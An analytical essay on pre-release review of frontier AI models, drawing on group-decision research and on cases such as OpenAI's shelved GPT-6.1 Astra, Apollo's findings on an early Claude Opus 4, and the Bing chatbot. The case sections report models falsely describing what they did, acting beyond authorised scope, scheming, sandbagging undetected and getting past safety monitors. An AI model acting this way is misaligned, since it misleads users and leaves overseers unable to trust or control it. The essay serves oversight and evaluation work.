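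A release panel could easily miss a risk when the evidence is split among its members. Suppose everyone has read the same reassuring benchmark scores, while a biologist, a security tester and a psychologist each know of a different worrying result. Each result seems too minor to justify a delay, but the three together would justify one. The panel might spend an hour discussing the benchmark scores and approve the release without considering the three results together.

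Psychologists now call this arrangement a hidden profile, and many have repeated the experiment. *Twenty-Five Years of Hidden Profiles in Group Decision Making* (Lu, Yuan and McLeod, 2012) combined the results of 65 studies. Groups with divided information were eight times less likely to find the best option than groups whose members all had the full information. Most of the groups had three or four members, but the limited evidence from larger ones suggests that the problem gets worse as groups grow. This is evidence against conducting a broad review as one big meeting.

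Talking longer about familiar facts doesn't seem to help. Winquist and Larson (1998), in *Information pooling*, asked groups of three which of two professors had been nominated for a teaching award. The groups mostly discussed what all three members already knew, but only the amount of unshared information they discussed affected the quality of their decisions. In *Information Exchange in Group Decision Making*, groups still chose the inferior option most of the time, even when members had the same goals and were paid for good choices. Mesmer-Magnus and DeChurch found a similar pattern outside hidden-profile experiments. Their *Information Sharing and Team Performance* combined 72 studies covering 4,795 groups and found that teams that shared more information performed better.

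People may still choose badly even when they have all the facts. Greitemeyer and Schulz-Hardt, in *Preference-consistent evaluation of information in the hidden profile paradigm*, gave people partial information about job candidates and then a written record of a discussion that included all the facts. Nobody had interrupted them or pressed them to agree, but they hardly ever found the best candidate. As the paper's title suggests, people judge new facts in light of the preference they already have. A company should therefore show reviewers the complete file before asking for their opinions, because a reviewer who has already formed an opinion from a summary may discount later information.

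### Groups that disagree from the start

Members of a group have more reason to compare what they know if they prefer different options. Stasser and Titus expected such disagreement to help. To test this, they divided the information so that half of a group would lean towards candidate B and half towards C. Only 12% of these groups chose A, compared with 24% of groups whose members all received information favouring B. The difference could be due to chance, but the result does not support the idea that disagreement helps.

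Schulz-Hardt, Brodbeck and colleagues (2006), in *Group Decision Making in Hidden Profile Situations*, controlled disagreement more directly. Groups of three students acted as an airline committee choosing one of four candidates to pilot long-distance flights. The best candidate had seven good points and three bad ones, and each of the others had four good and six bad. But the researchers divided the information so that the best candidate looked like the worst to each member. They asked the students which candidate they preferred, then grouped them according to their answers.

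| Before the discussion | Number of groups | Chose the best candidate |
|---|---|---|
| All three prefer the same wrong candidate | 28 | 7% |
| Members disagree and all are wrong | 46 | 26% |
| Members disagree and one is right | 42 | 62% |
| All three have complete information | 19 | 100% |

Unsurprisingly, groups did better when one member already had the right answer, but disagreement seemed to help even when everyone was wrong. Groups that disagreed talked for an average of 26 minutes, compared with 15 for groups that agreed, and brought up 71% of the available facts, compared with 54%. They also repeated facts more often, which gave members more chances to take them in. The success rate did not depend on whether one member disagreed with the other two or all three disagreed with each other.

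The gap between 7% and 26% was barely statistically significant, and the researchers could not assign students to groups entirely at random because the groups depended on the students' preferences. Still, the result suggests that an objector can improve a decision by being wrong in a different way from everyone else. A company that judged its dissent channel only by how many objections were correct would undervalue it.

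The same experiment also provides some support for having a single decision-maker. In a trial of the materials, Schulz-Hardt and colleagues gave the complete profiles to 71 students working alone, and 87% chose the best candidate, compared with only 35% of the groups with divided information. One person who has read everything may judge better than three people who have each read a part. This supports requiring reviewers to write down what they know and giving it all to the person who decides. The argument is limited because few people can judge a virology experiment and a software exploit equally well, whereas anyone can understand a list of a pilot's strengths.

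### Experienced board members

Most of these participants were students, who had nothing at stake and no practice at such decisions. *Quality of group decisions by board members* (Coffeng, van Steenbergen and colleagues, 2021) reports a similar experiment with 141 board members of Dutch non-profit organisations, who were paid professionals. In groups of three, they chose one of three candidates for a management job. Eight other board members had earlier read the complete profiles, and all had picked the same candidate as the best.

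Of the 42 groups that reached a decision, 8 (19%) chose the right candidate, about the same share as among the students in 1985. When most members of a group preferred a candidate beforehand, the group chose that candidate 83% of the time. Members rated their confidence that they had chosen well at 5 out of 7 on average, and the groups that were right were no more confident than those that were wrong. A release panel's confidence may be an equally poor guide to whether it has considered the evidence properly.

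A lone member with the right answer had much less influence here than in the airline experiment. In 16 groups, exactly one member preferred the best candidate beforehand, and only two of those groups chose that candidate. In seven of the 16, all three members preferred different candidates, and none of the seven chose the best one. This small sample casts some doubt on how reliably dissent helps. The board members had only 15 minutes and used about 11, and nobody told them that their information differed. The students in the airline experiment knew that each of them had unique facts, and those who disagreed talked for more than twice as long.

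Coffeng and colleagues also tried two ways of structuring the discussion. In some groups, each member presented the case for and against a randomly drawn candidate. Others filled in a table of each candidate's strengths and weaknesses. These groups took longer and felt they had weighed the pros and cons better, but 3 of 21 chose the best candidate, compared with 5 of 21 groups that had no procedure. The study is too small to show that procedures do harm, but it does show that a procedure can make people feel thorough without improving their decision. This is a good reason to distrust an untested release checklist.

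Even when professionals took part, these experiments differed from a release meeting in important ways. The researchers arranged the facts so that first impressions were wrong. In most real decisions, the facts that everyone knows probably support the right choice, so the results don't show that four out of five release decisions are mistaken. The participants also had to rely on memory, because the researchers took away their information sheets before the discussion. Reviewers at an AI company can reread the file, and if they disagree about a safeguard, they can test it.

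A release meeting is harder than these experiments in other ways too. The researchers knew the right answer and had made every fact about equally important. A release panel may not know which of a thousand test results matters, and if it holds back a model, it may never learn whether the model would have done harm. The participants were also mostly strangers without a boss in the room, so they risked little by speaking up. An employee who remembers an unwelcome fact about a model and sees that it matters may still keep quiet for fear of angering a boss.

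### Sincere dissenters and devil's advocates

A company that assigns someone to argue against a release is using an old practice of the Catholic Church, which for centuries had an official, known as the devil's advocate, argue against each proposed saint. In two experiments, the psychologist Charlan Nemeth compared assigned dissent with dissent from people who actually disagreed.

Nemeth describes an experiment on dissent in Spirituality & Health's *How to Make the Best Decisions* (2018). Groups of four sat behind partitions and discussed by computer how much compensation an injured person should receive. Participants didn't know that the researchers had written all the messages they received. Everyone initially favoured a low sum. In some groups, one apparent member then argued for a high sum, seemingly out of conviction. In others, that member made the same arguments after the experimenter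 asked for a devil's advocate. People who faced the sincere dissenter later listed more thoughts of their own and considered both sides, while those who faced the devil's advocate came up with more arguments for what they already believed.

One possible explanation is that the advocate seemed insincere. *Devil's advocate versus authentic dissent* (Nemeth, Brown and Rogers, 2001) tested this by comparing a sincere dissenter with three kinds of devil's advocate: one whose own view the group did not know, one known to disagree with the case she was making, and one known to believe it. The groups discussed a management problem for eight rounds, again with identical arguments, and each participant then proposed as many solutions as possible. People who had faced the sincere dissenter proposed more and better solutions than those who had faced any of the advocates. It made no difference whether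 the advocate believed her case.

This last result matters for a company that wants to make dissent routine. If a manager appoints a tester who has doubts as devil's advocate, to give her permission to speak, her colleagues may treat a real warning as a performance. Nemeth suggests that people respond differently to an advocate than to a real dissenter partly because they can't change the mind of someone playing a part. It would probably be better to ask everyone whether they object, and to let the tester raise her doubts in her own name.

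But neither experiment measured whether a group reached the right decision. Thinking of more solutions is useful in a management exercise, but a release panel mostly needs to notice that a particular safeguard doesn't work. Results are more favourable to devil's advocates in studies that measured the quality of decisions. Valacich and Schwenk, in *Devil′s advocacy and dialectical inquiry effects*, summarise earlier research in which groups with a devil's advocate performed better than groups that relied on an expert's advice without any built-in conflict. *Uncovering hidden profiles* reports that groups with a devil's advocate made better decisions than groups that talked freely, though they also had more personal conflict, which could make a decision harder to carry out. According to the same paper, the benefit may shrink when the best option is better hidden. A review that Coffeng and colleagues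 cite found no reliable benefit in hidden-profile experiments.

These findings can be reconciled, because Nemeth compared assigned dissent with sincere dissent, whereas the others compared it with no organised dissent. An assigned critic is probably better than no critic and worse than a colleague who sincerely disagrees. A red team that can demonstrate an attack is harder to dismiss than either. Colleagues may discount an argument because of who makes it, but they can check for themselves whether a prompt gets dangerous instructions out of the model.

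### Groupthink

Many people would attribute a bad group decision to groupthink, a term that the psychologist Irving Janis popularised in 1972. Janis argued that members of a close-knit group can want agreement so much that they stop examining their choices. They believe they are invulnerable and morally right, put pressure on doubters and keep unwelcome information from the leader. The theory would apply well to a small, loyal team about to launch a product it has worked on for months.

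Janis based his theory of groupthink on historical cases. He used it to explain the American failures at Pearl Harbor and the Bay of Pigs and the escalation of the wars in Korea and Vietnam, and contrasted these with the Marshall Plan and the Cuban missile crisis, which he considered well handled. Later writers applied the idea to many other disasters, including the launch of the space shuttle Challenger. A clear weakness of this method is that a researcher who already knows a decision ended badly will easily see pressure and overconfidence in the records, and may not look for the same signs behind decisions that went well.

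Some of the historical research is more careful. *Alive and Well after 25 Years* (Esser, 1998), a review of groupthink research, describes a study of how American presidents and their advisers made decisions in 19 international crises. The more faults there were in their deliberation, such as considering few alternatives, the worse the outcome tended to be for the United States. This supports the view that careless deliberation leads to bad results, but it doesn't show that closeness among the advisers caused the carelessness. Another team in Esser's review analysed ten historical cases and agreed with Janis's classification of the ones he had studied. They found that faults in a group's structure and procedures were strongly linked to the pursuit of agreement, but that closeness had little to do with it.

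Laboratory tests have been less favourable to Janis's groupthink model. Park's *A comprehensive empirical investigation of the relationships among variables of the groupthink model* (2000) tested all 24 of the model's variables together by recording and analysing the discussions of 64 groups of four. Only 2 of 23 predictions held up. *Groupthink*, another laboratory study, varied how close-knit groups were and how good their procedures were. Moderately close groups made the best decisions, while very close groups without adequate procedures tended to make the worst. Janis would have predicted the second finding, but the first suggests that some closeness helps, perhaps because people who know each other find it easier to disagree.

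These experiments aren't a fair test of everything Janis described. Students who met an hour ago have little loyalty to protect, and no experimenter can recreate the pressure on a president's advisers in wartime. But defenders of the theory can't count the cases that inspired it as evidence while dismissing every failed experiment as unrealistic. Groupthink is best treated as a list of things to look out for, some better supported than others. One reanalysis that Esser describes found that the best predictors of groupthink were isolation from outsiders, a leader who promotes a favoured option, and members who are too alike. A company can address each of these without breaking up a team that works well together. For instance, the chief executive can speak last, and the panel can include someone from outside the company.

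### Fast decisions in companies

None of these experiments tested whether an organisation loses anything by deciding fast. Kathleen Eisenhardt, a management researcher, studied this question in *Making Fast Strategic Decisions in High-Velocity Environments* (1989). She examined how the top managers of eight microcomputer companies made major decisions, such as whether to develop a new product or change strategy. The fast companies took up to about four months to decide, and the slow ones took six months to more than a year.

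The fast companies used more information and considered more alternatives than the slow ones. Their managers closely followed current business figures and met often to discuss them, so they already understood the situation when they had to decide. Slower companies relied more on planning and forecasts. The fast companies also compared several options at once, while the slow ones tended to investigate one option, find it inadequate and start again with the next.

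When managers at the fast companies disagreed, they tried to reach consensus. If they couldn't, the chief executive and the manager most concerned made the decision after hearing the others. This is close to having one decision-maker and a right to dissent. The slow companies often waited for everyone to agree or for a deadline to force a choice. The fast companies' chief executives also consulted widely but tended to rely most on one or two experienced advisers.

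In Eisenhardt's sample of eight companies, those that decided fast also performed better, but a sample that small can't show that speed was the reason. Capable managers may both decide faster and get better results, and a company in trouble may hesitate because all of its options are bad.

Judge and Miller (1991), in *Antecedents and Outcomes of Decision Speed in Different Environmental Contexts*, studied 32 organisations in three industries. In all three, organisations that considered more alternatives at once made faster decisions, but faster decisions were associated with better performance only where the business environment was changing rapidly. Speed seems to help when an opportunity will soon disappear, which is often true of a new AI model because a competitor may release a similar one within weeks.

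The companies Eisenhardt studied resemble AI companies only partly. Their managers were choosing products and strategies in the 1980s, and a bad choice usually hurt their own company, so researchers could learn something about the quality of a decision from the company's results. A mistaken decision to release an AI model may injure people who have never used it while the company's revenue keeps rising, so an AI company could look like one of Eisenhardt's successes and still be making dangerous decisions. The time scales also differ. A finding that companies do better when they take three months instead of twelve provides little evidence about whether a safety review can shrink from three weeks to three days, especially if some of the tests need two weeks to run.

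The fast companies' habits are easier to copy than their speed. A company can test a model throughout its training and internal use, so that reviewers start seeing the evidence before launch week. It can also prepare plans for a full release, a release to vetted users and a delay at the same time. If a tester then finds a serious problem on the last day, the decision-maker can switch to another prepared plan instead of launching anyway or starting the planning again.

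## What review before release has caught and missed

Experiments with students and board members can't establish whether a review of a frontier model finds the dangers that matter. Past reviews are more direct evidence, but developers have published only a handful of cases in which a review changed a release.

### GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on September 3, 2026, and planned to release its successor, GPT-6.1 Astra, in October. On September 28, the company confirmed that it had scrapped the new model. Zeff (2026) reported in *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns* that OpenAI researchers had raised concerns during internal testing, when the launch was days or weeks away.

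GPT-6.1 Astra wrote better than earlier models and was better at finishing difficult tasks without human help. But it was more deceptive than its predecessor, and didn't always tell users truthfully what it had and hadn't done. It also did worse than its predecessor at what OpenAI calls "scope authorization", continuing tasks without asking for permission and sometimes using outside tools and services even when this might be unsafe. These faults are more dangerous together, because a user who receives a false report can't notice and undo an action they never allowed.

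*OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (Beaumont, 2026) reports that OpenAI's latest model had become more persistent, and that the company had to weigh this against the model's unauthorised behaviour. Persistence helps an agent finish its work, but it may also lead the agent to exceed its limits. A reviewer who only counted completed tasks would have seen an improvement. OpenAI noticed the problem because it also ran alignment tests and compared the results with those of the previous model.

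Insiders who knew the model well found the fault, apparently without help from outside testers, which supports the argument for leaving review to staff close to the model. But the researchers' concerns mattered only because someone with authority acted on them, and it is unclear who did. News reports don't say whether the Safety Advisory Group recommended shelving the model or whether anyone argued for release. Fazl Barez, who leads an AI governance programme at Oxford, welcomed the decision in Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to news that Open AI has halted roll out*, but said outsiders need a way to determine how companies make such choices. Without one, they can't tell whether a small team, a broad review or a single executive deserves the credit.

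It is also hard to tell whether the hold was correct. Andrea Baronchelli, a professor of complexity science, told the Science Media Centre that nobody would ask whether a carmaker should sell a car whose brakes sometimes fail. He added that the published information doesn't show how likely this model was to cause harm. OpenAI has said that the model was worse than its predecessor, a convenient comparison because staff can run the same tests on both. But this doesn't show whether the model was safe enough to release, since a model can be worse than a very safe predecessor and still be acceptable. A model can also improve on a dangerous predecessor and still be dangerous. That possibility deserves attention here because the UK's AI Security Institute saw GPT-6 Astra carry out unauthorised attacks in simulations.

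OpenAI gave up a launch, but the decision may also have brought it some benefit. The news came one day before AI executives were due to meet President Trump, while the industry was under pressure over misbehaving agents. A company may find it easier to cancel a release when the public is already worried.

OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra about seven weeks later. The *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), dated November 17, has a section on "Blocker Deception", so the company apparently kept testing for at least one of the two faults. Barez had warned that training a model to do better on the tests that exposed a problem doesn't necessarily remove the problem's cause. Once developers have trained against a test, passing it is weaker evidence than passing it the first time would have been. Reviewers of a repaired model therefore need new tests that the training team hasn't seen.

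### Claude Opus 4 and Claude Mythos Preview

In 2025, Anthropic let Apollo Research test an early version of its model Claude Opus 4. Apollo found that this version schemed and deceived at high rates in the tests, and advised Anthropic not to release it. Anthropic released a later version, which it said fixed a training fault in the early one, and published Apollo's advice in the model's system card.

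It is unclear whether Apollo's advice prevented a mistaken release, because Apollo had no power to stop the release and Anthropic might have changed the early version anyway. But the review was well timed, since Apollo saw the model while Anthropic could still change it. Anthropic also helped by publishing the warning, which let readers compare the released model with the version that had alarmed Apollo.

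Anthropic limited access to Claude Mythos Preview in 2026 because of its cyber abilities, which attackers could also use. More alignment training would not have solved this problem, since even a model that does exactly what its user wants is dangerous if the user wants to break into a bank's computers.

Limiting access to a model is often better than releasing it fully or holding it back, because some defenders can use it while most attackers can't. OpenAI made a similar choice for GPT-6 Astra, initially opening its advanced cybersecurity work to a group of testers and planning to extend it to more defenders through the Daybreak programme. But this approach depends on how well the company vets its users and protects their accounts. It also does nothing about harm the model might cause inside the company.

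### A weakness that did not stop a release

A review can also uncover a problem that the company decides to accept. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published with GPT-6 Astra, reports that Astra was harder to monitor than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra had more control over its written reasoning and was less likely to include incriminating information in it. When testers told it to evade the company's monitors, it could sandbag (deliberately do badly on a test) without being noticed. It could also sometimes get past the monitors when testers asked it to carry out certain acts of sabotage.

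OpenAI released the model anyway. It argued that these results came largely from tests in which staff had told the model to evade monitoring, and that in other tests Astra was less likely than Sol to break safety and security restrictions. In a simulation based on more than 54,000 staff Codex tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour. OpenAI also began monitoring all external use in which the model operates tools.

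OpenAI concluded from tests of the model's behaviour that its ability to hide misbehaviour wasn't an urgent danger. That argument is reasonable, but the tests are less reassuring for a model that can underperform without being noticed, because such a model might also behave better than usual when it suspects it is being tested. OpenAI partly acknowledges this and says it needs ways of auditing alignment that don't depend on reading a model's reasoning.

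Outsiders had some access before the launch. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), published on the day of release, has sections on alignment tests by the UK's AI Security Institute and Apollo Research. OpenAI concluded from its own tests that Astra was better than Sol at staying within its authorised scope, while the institute observed more unauthorised attacks than with earlier models. Both can be right because the tests used different scenarios. But someone who saw only OpenAI's results would have thought better of the model than someone who saw both. This is good evidence for using a broad range of tests, though the institute's findings did not prevent the release.

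### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, OpenAI models reached Hugging Face's systems during a test of their cyberattack abilities. According to OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*, the company had reduced the models' safeguards to test those abilities fully, and nobody had instructed them to target Hugging Face.

OpenAI later tested the safeguards its public products used at the time and believes they would have prevented the incident. If so, a review at release could have correctly found those safeguards adequate. The harm occurred because the safeguards were not fully in place during testing. A review at release comes too late to prevent this kind of harm, however many people take part and however much authority they have.

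The incident also shows a risk of more testing. Testers sometimes have to remove a model's protections to find out how dangerous it could be. A broader review may include more of these tests, and each could go wrong. Companies should still test their models, since a company that doesn't know what its model can do is unlikely to protect the public from it. But someone should review a dangerous test before it starts, much as a laboratory reviews an experiment with a pathogen.

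Before it released GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI isolated the model more strictly during development and monitored all its activity, including its reasoning. It also introduced an alignment evaluation that can block a model before staff begin to use it. The Next Web reports in *OpenAI says it has overtaken Anthropic* that the new monitoring uses about 20% more computing power, and that 15 state attorneys general have ordered the company to preserve evidence from the incident. In 2026, outside testers found gaps in OpenAI's internal monitoring, and the company then extended the monitoring.

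| Case | Who found the problem | Access and timing | What changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4, early version (2025) | Apollo Research | Tests of an early version before release | Anthropic released a later version and published the warning |
| Claude Mythos Preview (2026) | Anthropic | Its own model, before general release | Anthropic limited access |
| Hugging Face incident (July 2026) | No reviewer prevented it | The harm occurred during internal testing | OpenAI added isolation, monitoring and an earlier check |
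| GPT-6 Astra (September 2026) | OpenAI, on monitoring | Its own model, before release | OpenAI disclosed the weakness, added monitoring and released the model |
| GPT-6.1 Astra (September 2026) | OpenAI's researchers | Internal tests shortly before the planned launch | OpenAI cancelled the release |

### Rare failures and groups of agents

Even a careful review will miss some rare faults. Suppose a model takes a seriously harmful action once in every 100,000 tasks. If testers give it 54,000 tasks, the number in OpenAI's simulation, the chance that they see the action at least once is 1 − (1 − 1/100,000)^54,000, or about 42%. If users then give the model ten million tasks a day, it will take the harmful action about 100 times a day.

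A model that passes every trial may also still have rare failures. If testers see no failures in n independent trials, they can be 95% confident only that the failure rate is below about 3/n. With 54,000 trials, that limit is about one in 18,000. To have a 95% chance of seeing a failure that occurs once in 100,000 tasks, they would need about 300,000 trials. The trials would also have to resemble real use, and the testers would have to recognise the failure.

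Automated testing helps find rare faults because a small team can run hundreds of thousands of trials if it has enough computing power. A staged release also helps because the first users provide more varied tasks than the testers could invent. Neither is enough for a fault that is both rare and catastrophic, so the company also needs safeguards that work even if the fault is present.

Some failures appear only when several agents work together. Baronchelli said his research shows that testing each agent alone doesn't always predict how a group will behave, because the size of the group can change the outcome. He worries that interaction could amplify a tendency to ignore limits and make that tendency harder to notice or stop. A company that tests one copy of a model and then lets customers run thousands hasn't tested the model as customers may use it. Testing large groups is expensive, though,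 and nobody can try every size and combination.

### What makes a review board work

Frontier developers publish too little about their reviews for anyone to compare their processes. Banks and hospitals have more experience of reviewing algorithms. In *Investigating Algorithm Review Boards for Organizational Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance*, Hadley, Blatecky and Comfort (2024) interviewed 17 practitioners between July and September 2023 about how their organisations oversee AI. Eight worked somewhere with a board or committee that reviewed algorithms. Four of these boards were in health, two in finance, one in government and one in technology.

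Five of the eight boards could decide whether an algorithm went ahead. The other three, including those in government and technology, could only advise. Of the five that could decide, one used a majority vote, one required unanimity, two sought consensus and one left the decision to its co-chairs. Requiring unanimity gives every member a veto, which risks blocking algorithms that should go ahead. Some boards reduced this risk by reviewing an algorithm several times during development and asking for changes, or by approving it with conditions. An objection raised early can improve the product without delaying its launch.

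These boards varied widely in speed. In one financial organisation, a low-risk algorithm could get approval almost at once, while a complex one took between two weeks and a month. In one health organisation, an algorithm that would work with electronic health records could take more than a year to approve, with several checkpoints of three to seven weeks each. OpenAI planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra within two months of GPT-6 Astra. A process like the financial organisation's could fit that schedule, but one like the health organisation's would require OpenAI to release far fewer models.

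The boards had found some ways to save time. Three interviewees said that riskier algorithms received stricter review. Two boards with 12 or more members divided the work among subcommittees of three or four people, so that a broad board could handle each case with a small team. Members of most finance and health boards reviewed documents separately and met only when necessary. One organisation had required all its developers to present their reports to the board in person, but stopped because it was too hard to find times when everyone was free, the kind of coordination problem that Brooks described.

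Five boards relied on volunteers, while the other three made review part of certain people's jobs. One interviewee said volunteers didn't always contribute on time, because their main work came first. A frontier company would probably have the same problem in the weeks before a launch, when the specialists it needs for a review are busiest. It could avoid this by giving reviewers protected time and judging their performance partly on the quality of their reviews.

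Thirteen of the 17 people Hadley and colleagues interviewed named the conflict between responsible AI and profit as a challenge. Seven of them said people saw governance as losing money because it slowed development. When asked what makes oversight succeed, ten interviewees mentioned fitting it into the organisation's existing procedures, such as risk management and legal audit. Six mentioned support from leaders, and the study paraphrases one of them as saying, "If your boss cares, you care." Six interviewees also said enforcing responsibility was difficult, especially where the board lacked the power to stop an algorithm.

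Four organisations had given one person the power to approve algorithms, and three of these also had a board. Interviewees liked the speed and clear responsibility, but worried that one person would know too little and have too much work, might have a conflict of interest, and would leave a gap when they left. They preferred a board of people with different expertise. Most of these objections apply to someone who decides alone, so they are weaker when the decision-maker must first hear a group of specialists. Protecting dissent doesn't remove a conflict of interest, though it can make one easier to see.

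The study offers practical ideas but doesn't show which arrangement works best. The researchers contacted 35 people, some of them through a conference on fairness in AI, so those who agreed to talk were probably more sympathetic to oversight than most of their colleagues. Each organisation's story comes from one employee, and nobody compared the boards' decisions with what happened afterwards. All five boards with real authority were in health or finance, which are heavily regulated and already used to formal review. These boards may work well because they can say no, because regulators are watching, or both. Only one of the five interviewees in technology had a board.

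None of the interviewees could say what level of performance would count as success. Some boards counted reviews and approvals, and one organisation took a lack of public failures as a good sign. Two interviewees wanted to track how many mistakes their boards caught. Without such figures, reviewers may struggle to defend their jobs. One interviewee said responsible AI staff are often among the first fired because they do badly on measures designed for programmers.

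### Why the evidence is incomplete

Frontier AI reviews are also hard to judge by their results, because a successful review usually leaves nothing for the public to see. Testers find a fault, the developers retrain the model, and customers receive a version without the fault. Even a cancelled release may stay secret if the company never announced the model. Ray (2026) notes in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* that OpenAI did not confirm it had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra until The Wall Street Journal had reported it. It is unclear whether the company would otherwise have announced the decision.

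Companies also choose which findings to disclose. A developer may publish a frightening problem it has fixed, because this makes its testing look rigorous, and keep quiet about one it decided to accept. OpenAI deserves credit for reporting that GPT-6 Astra was harder to monitor, since this was an unflattering result about a model it was about to sell. But readers can't tell what it left out. Rules that let outside testers publish their findings would help. The protocols for OpenAI's embedded assessments cover publication, disclosure of conflicts of interest and dispute resolution, so the four organisations involved may eventually provide a fuller account.

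Failures are more likely to become public when people can see the harm and trace it to a model. A company whose systems are broken into by a model has good reason to complain. But if a model gives slightly worse medical advice to millions of people, perhaps nobody will trace the harm to its release. OpenAI's 2025 update to GPT-4o, which made the model excessively flattering, was noticed quickly because users could see the fault in their own conversations.

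False holds, where a review stops a model that should have been released, are the hardest errors to find. OpenAI never released GPT-6.1 Astra, so nobody can check whether it would have caused a disaster or just a few annoying incidents that users would gladly have accepted in return for a better assistant. Counting only the bad releases that a review stopped would make the strictest reviewers look best, even if they also stopped many good ones.

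No one knows whether a smaller team would have found the same problems. Three researchers with good tests might have noticed everything that led OpenAI to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra. Anthropic's own staff might have been as worried as Apollo was about the early version of Claude Opus 4. A company could investigate this by asking a small team to record its decision and reasons before a wider review begins. After a few dozen releases, it could count how often the wider review had changed the decision and look at what new evidence had justified each change. If the wider review had almost never changed the decision, the company could shorten it or look for reviewers with different knowledge.

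Comparing the faults that two teams find separately could also give an estimate of how many both missed. Ecologists use this method to estimate the number of fish in a lake. They catch and mark some, then check what share of a second catch is marked. Suppose one team finds 12 faults in a model and another finds 10, including 6 that the first team also found. The second team has found half of the first team's faults, so if it is equally good at finding the others, its 10 faults are about half of the total. That suggests about 20 faults (12 × 10 ÷ 6), of which the teams have found 16 and missed 4. The estimate assumes that the teams work independently and that all faults are equally easy to find. If both teams run similar tests, they will find many of the same faults, and the estimate will be too low.

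## Releases made in haste and what went wrong

Outsiders usually learn more about a review when the release goes badly. Users post what the model did, former employees talk to reporters, and executives may have to explain themselves in public or in court. Between 2022 and 2025, Microsoft, OpenAI, Google and xAI each released a model or an update that drew this kind of scrutiny. Critics called several of these releases rushed, but a short testing period was clearly the main problem in only one. Nobody has traced any harm to that release.

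### Bing in India

In 2021, Microsoft and OpenAI set up processes for a joint Deployment Safety Board to review frontier models before their first release. Microsoft later wrote that the companies had agreed on capability levels that would trigger a review, and wanted such a process well before any law required one. Because both companies ran the board, it could in principle restrain either one if that company's staff were too eager to launch.

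The following year, Microsoft quietly tested a new version of its Bing search engine in India. Some OpenAI employees believed it contained GPT-4, which OpenAI had not yet released. In a New York Times article that the NZ Herald carried in June 2024, Daniel Kokotajlo, who signed the "Right to Warn" letter, said Microsoft had not obtained the board's approval, though he knew this only secondhand. He said the board learned of the test from reports that Bing was acting strangely towards users, and then did nothing to stop a wider rollout.

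Frank Shaw, a Microsoft spokesperson, denied that the Indian tests had used an OpenAI model and said that a predecessor of the board had approved Microsoft's first GPT-4 product in early 2023. Microsoft later confirmed that the test had involved GPT-4, according to *India was first GPT-4 test market without users knowing, report claims*, the Indian outlet Madhyamam's summary of a 2026 New Yorker investigation. Microsoft went ahead with the test even though OpenAI had reportedly advised against it.

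Rosie Campbell, who worked on OpenAI's AGI readiness team until 2024, raised the episode when she testified in Elon Musk's lawsuit against the company. She didn't think the model itself posed a huge risk, but she said OpenAI needed to "set strong precedents as the technology gets more powerful", as quoted in TechCrunch's *Elon Musk's lawsuit is putting OpenAI's safety record under the microscope*. This is a sensible way to judge the case, because everyone involved learns that review is optional when a company skips it, even for a fairly harmless model whose release may injure nobody.

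OpenAI's directors also had trouble finding out what the safety board had approved. In late 2022, Sam Altman told them that it had approved three "somewhat controversial" enhancements to GPT-4, but one director, Helen Toner, later learned that it had approved only one. Altman also didn't tell them about the test in India, according to *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman*, which summarises reporting by Keach Hagey of The Wall Street Journal. The test was one of the reasons the directors briefly fired him in 2023.

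Mira Murati, OpenAI's former chief technology officer, described a similar problem in a recorded deposition. She said Altman had not been truthful about whether a new model needed the safety board's review, according to Particle's *Mira Murati Testifies Sam Altman Misled Her on Safety Review*. Some of these witnesses had tried to remove Altman, and they were testifying in a competitor's lawsuit. Murati's testimony is harder to dismiss on those grounds because she supported his return in 2023, fearing the company would fall apart.

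The board may not have been very rigorous even when people used it. Toner testified that its methods became "somewhat less slapdash" over time, according to Lopatto, who reported from the courtroom for The Verge. But the main failure in India was one of authority, because nobody submitted the model to the board, and the board apparently took no action when it found out. Tasha McCauley, another former director, told the court that leaving such decisions to one chief executive was "very suboptimal" and argued for stronger government regulation.

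### The Bing chatbot in February 2023

Microsoft launched the new Bing as a limited preview in February 2023, about a month before OpenAI released GPT-4. In an account of its safety work, Microsoft (2023) wrote that it had spent months working with GPT-4 before the model's public release.

Within days of its release, Microsoft's Bing chatbot was behaving bizarrely. Fortune (2023) reported that it told Kevin Roose, a New York Times columnist, that its real name was Sydney, that it wanted to escape the search engine and that it loved him. It insulted other users, lied to them and sulked. The Wall Street Journal later reported that OpenAI had warned Microsoft about moving too fast, according to Business Today's *OpenAI warned Microsoft about rushing GPT-4 integration into Bing* (2023).

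People in India seem to have encountered similar behaviour months earlier. Semafor's *Early testers reported problems with Microsoft's rogue chatbot Sydney* criticised Microsoft for not initially revealing that it had tested the chatbot there, or what it had learned. Microsoft had been testing chatbots in India since late 2020, so some of the early complaints may concern an older model. Still, if its staff had read the complaints, they would have known what behaviour to look for.

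Microsoft traced the problem to long conversations, which it said could confuse the model. It limited users to five turns (one question and one reply each) per session and 50 per day. Microsoft justified the limits in *The new Bing & Edge* by noting that only about 1% of conversations had 50 or more messages. In a post several days later, *The new Bing and Edge*, the company promised to bring back longer chats. It wrote that such sessions "are not something we would typically find with internal testing" and that it was running an open preview to find unusual uses. Microsoft vice president Yusuf Mehdi had defended the same approach to Axios: "You can't build the perfect product in a lab." The NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Turmoil at OpenAI Points to Dangers of Testing Generative Artificial Intelligence* quotes him as an example of the approach it opposes.

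Microsoft is right that ordinary use would rarely have exposed the fault in a small test. If 1% of conversations reach 50 messages, a tester who held 50 typical conversations would have had only about a 40% chance of even one being that long (1 − 0.99⁵⁰). But a tester assigned to make the chatbot misbehave could have kept talking to it instead of behaving like a typical user, and a columnist found the problem in one sitting.

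The known harm was mostly distress and misinformation, and Microsoft needed several months before the model could hold long conversations without outbursts. OpenAI's reported warning suggests that haste contributed. But Microsoft had already had the model for months, so more time would probably have helped only if someone had used that time to test long conversations or read the complaints from India. I'd call this a failure of breadth, because the people who had seen the problem had too little influence on the people preparing the launch.

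### A week for GPT-4o

GPT-4o, which OpenAI launched in May 2024, was the company's first big chance to apply its Preparedness Framework. Some members of the safety team felt pressure to hurry the tests to meet the launch date company leaders had set. Staff received invitations to a launch party before testing began. "We basically failed at the process," one person told The Washington Post, whose investigation the Sun Journal republished.

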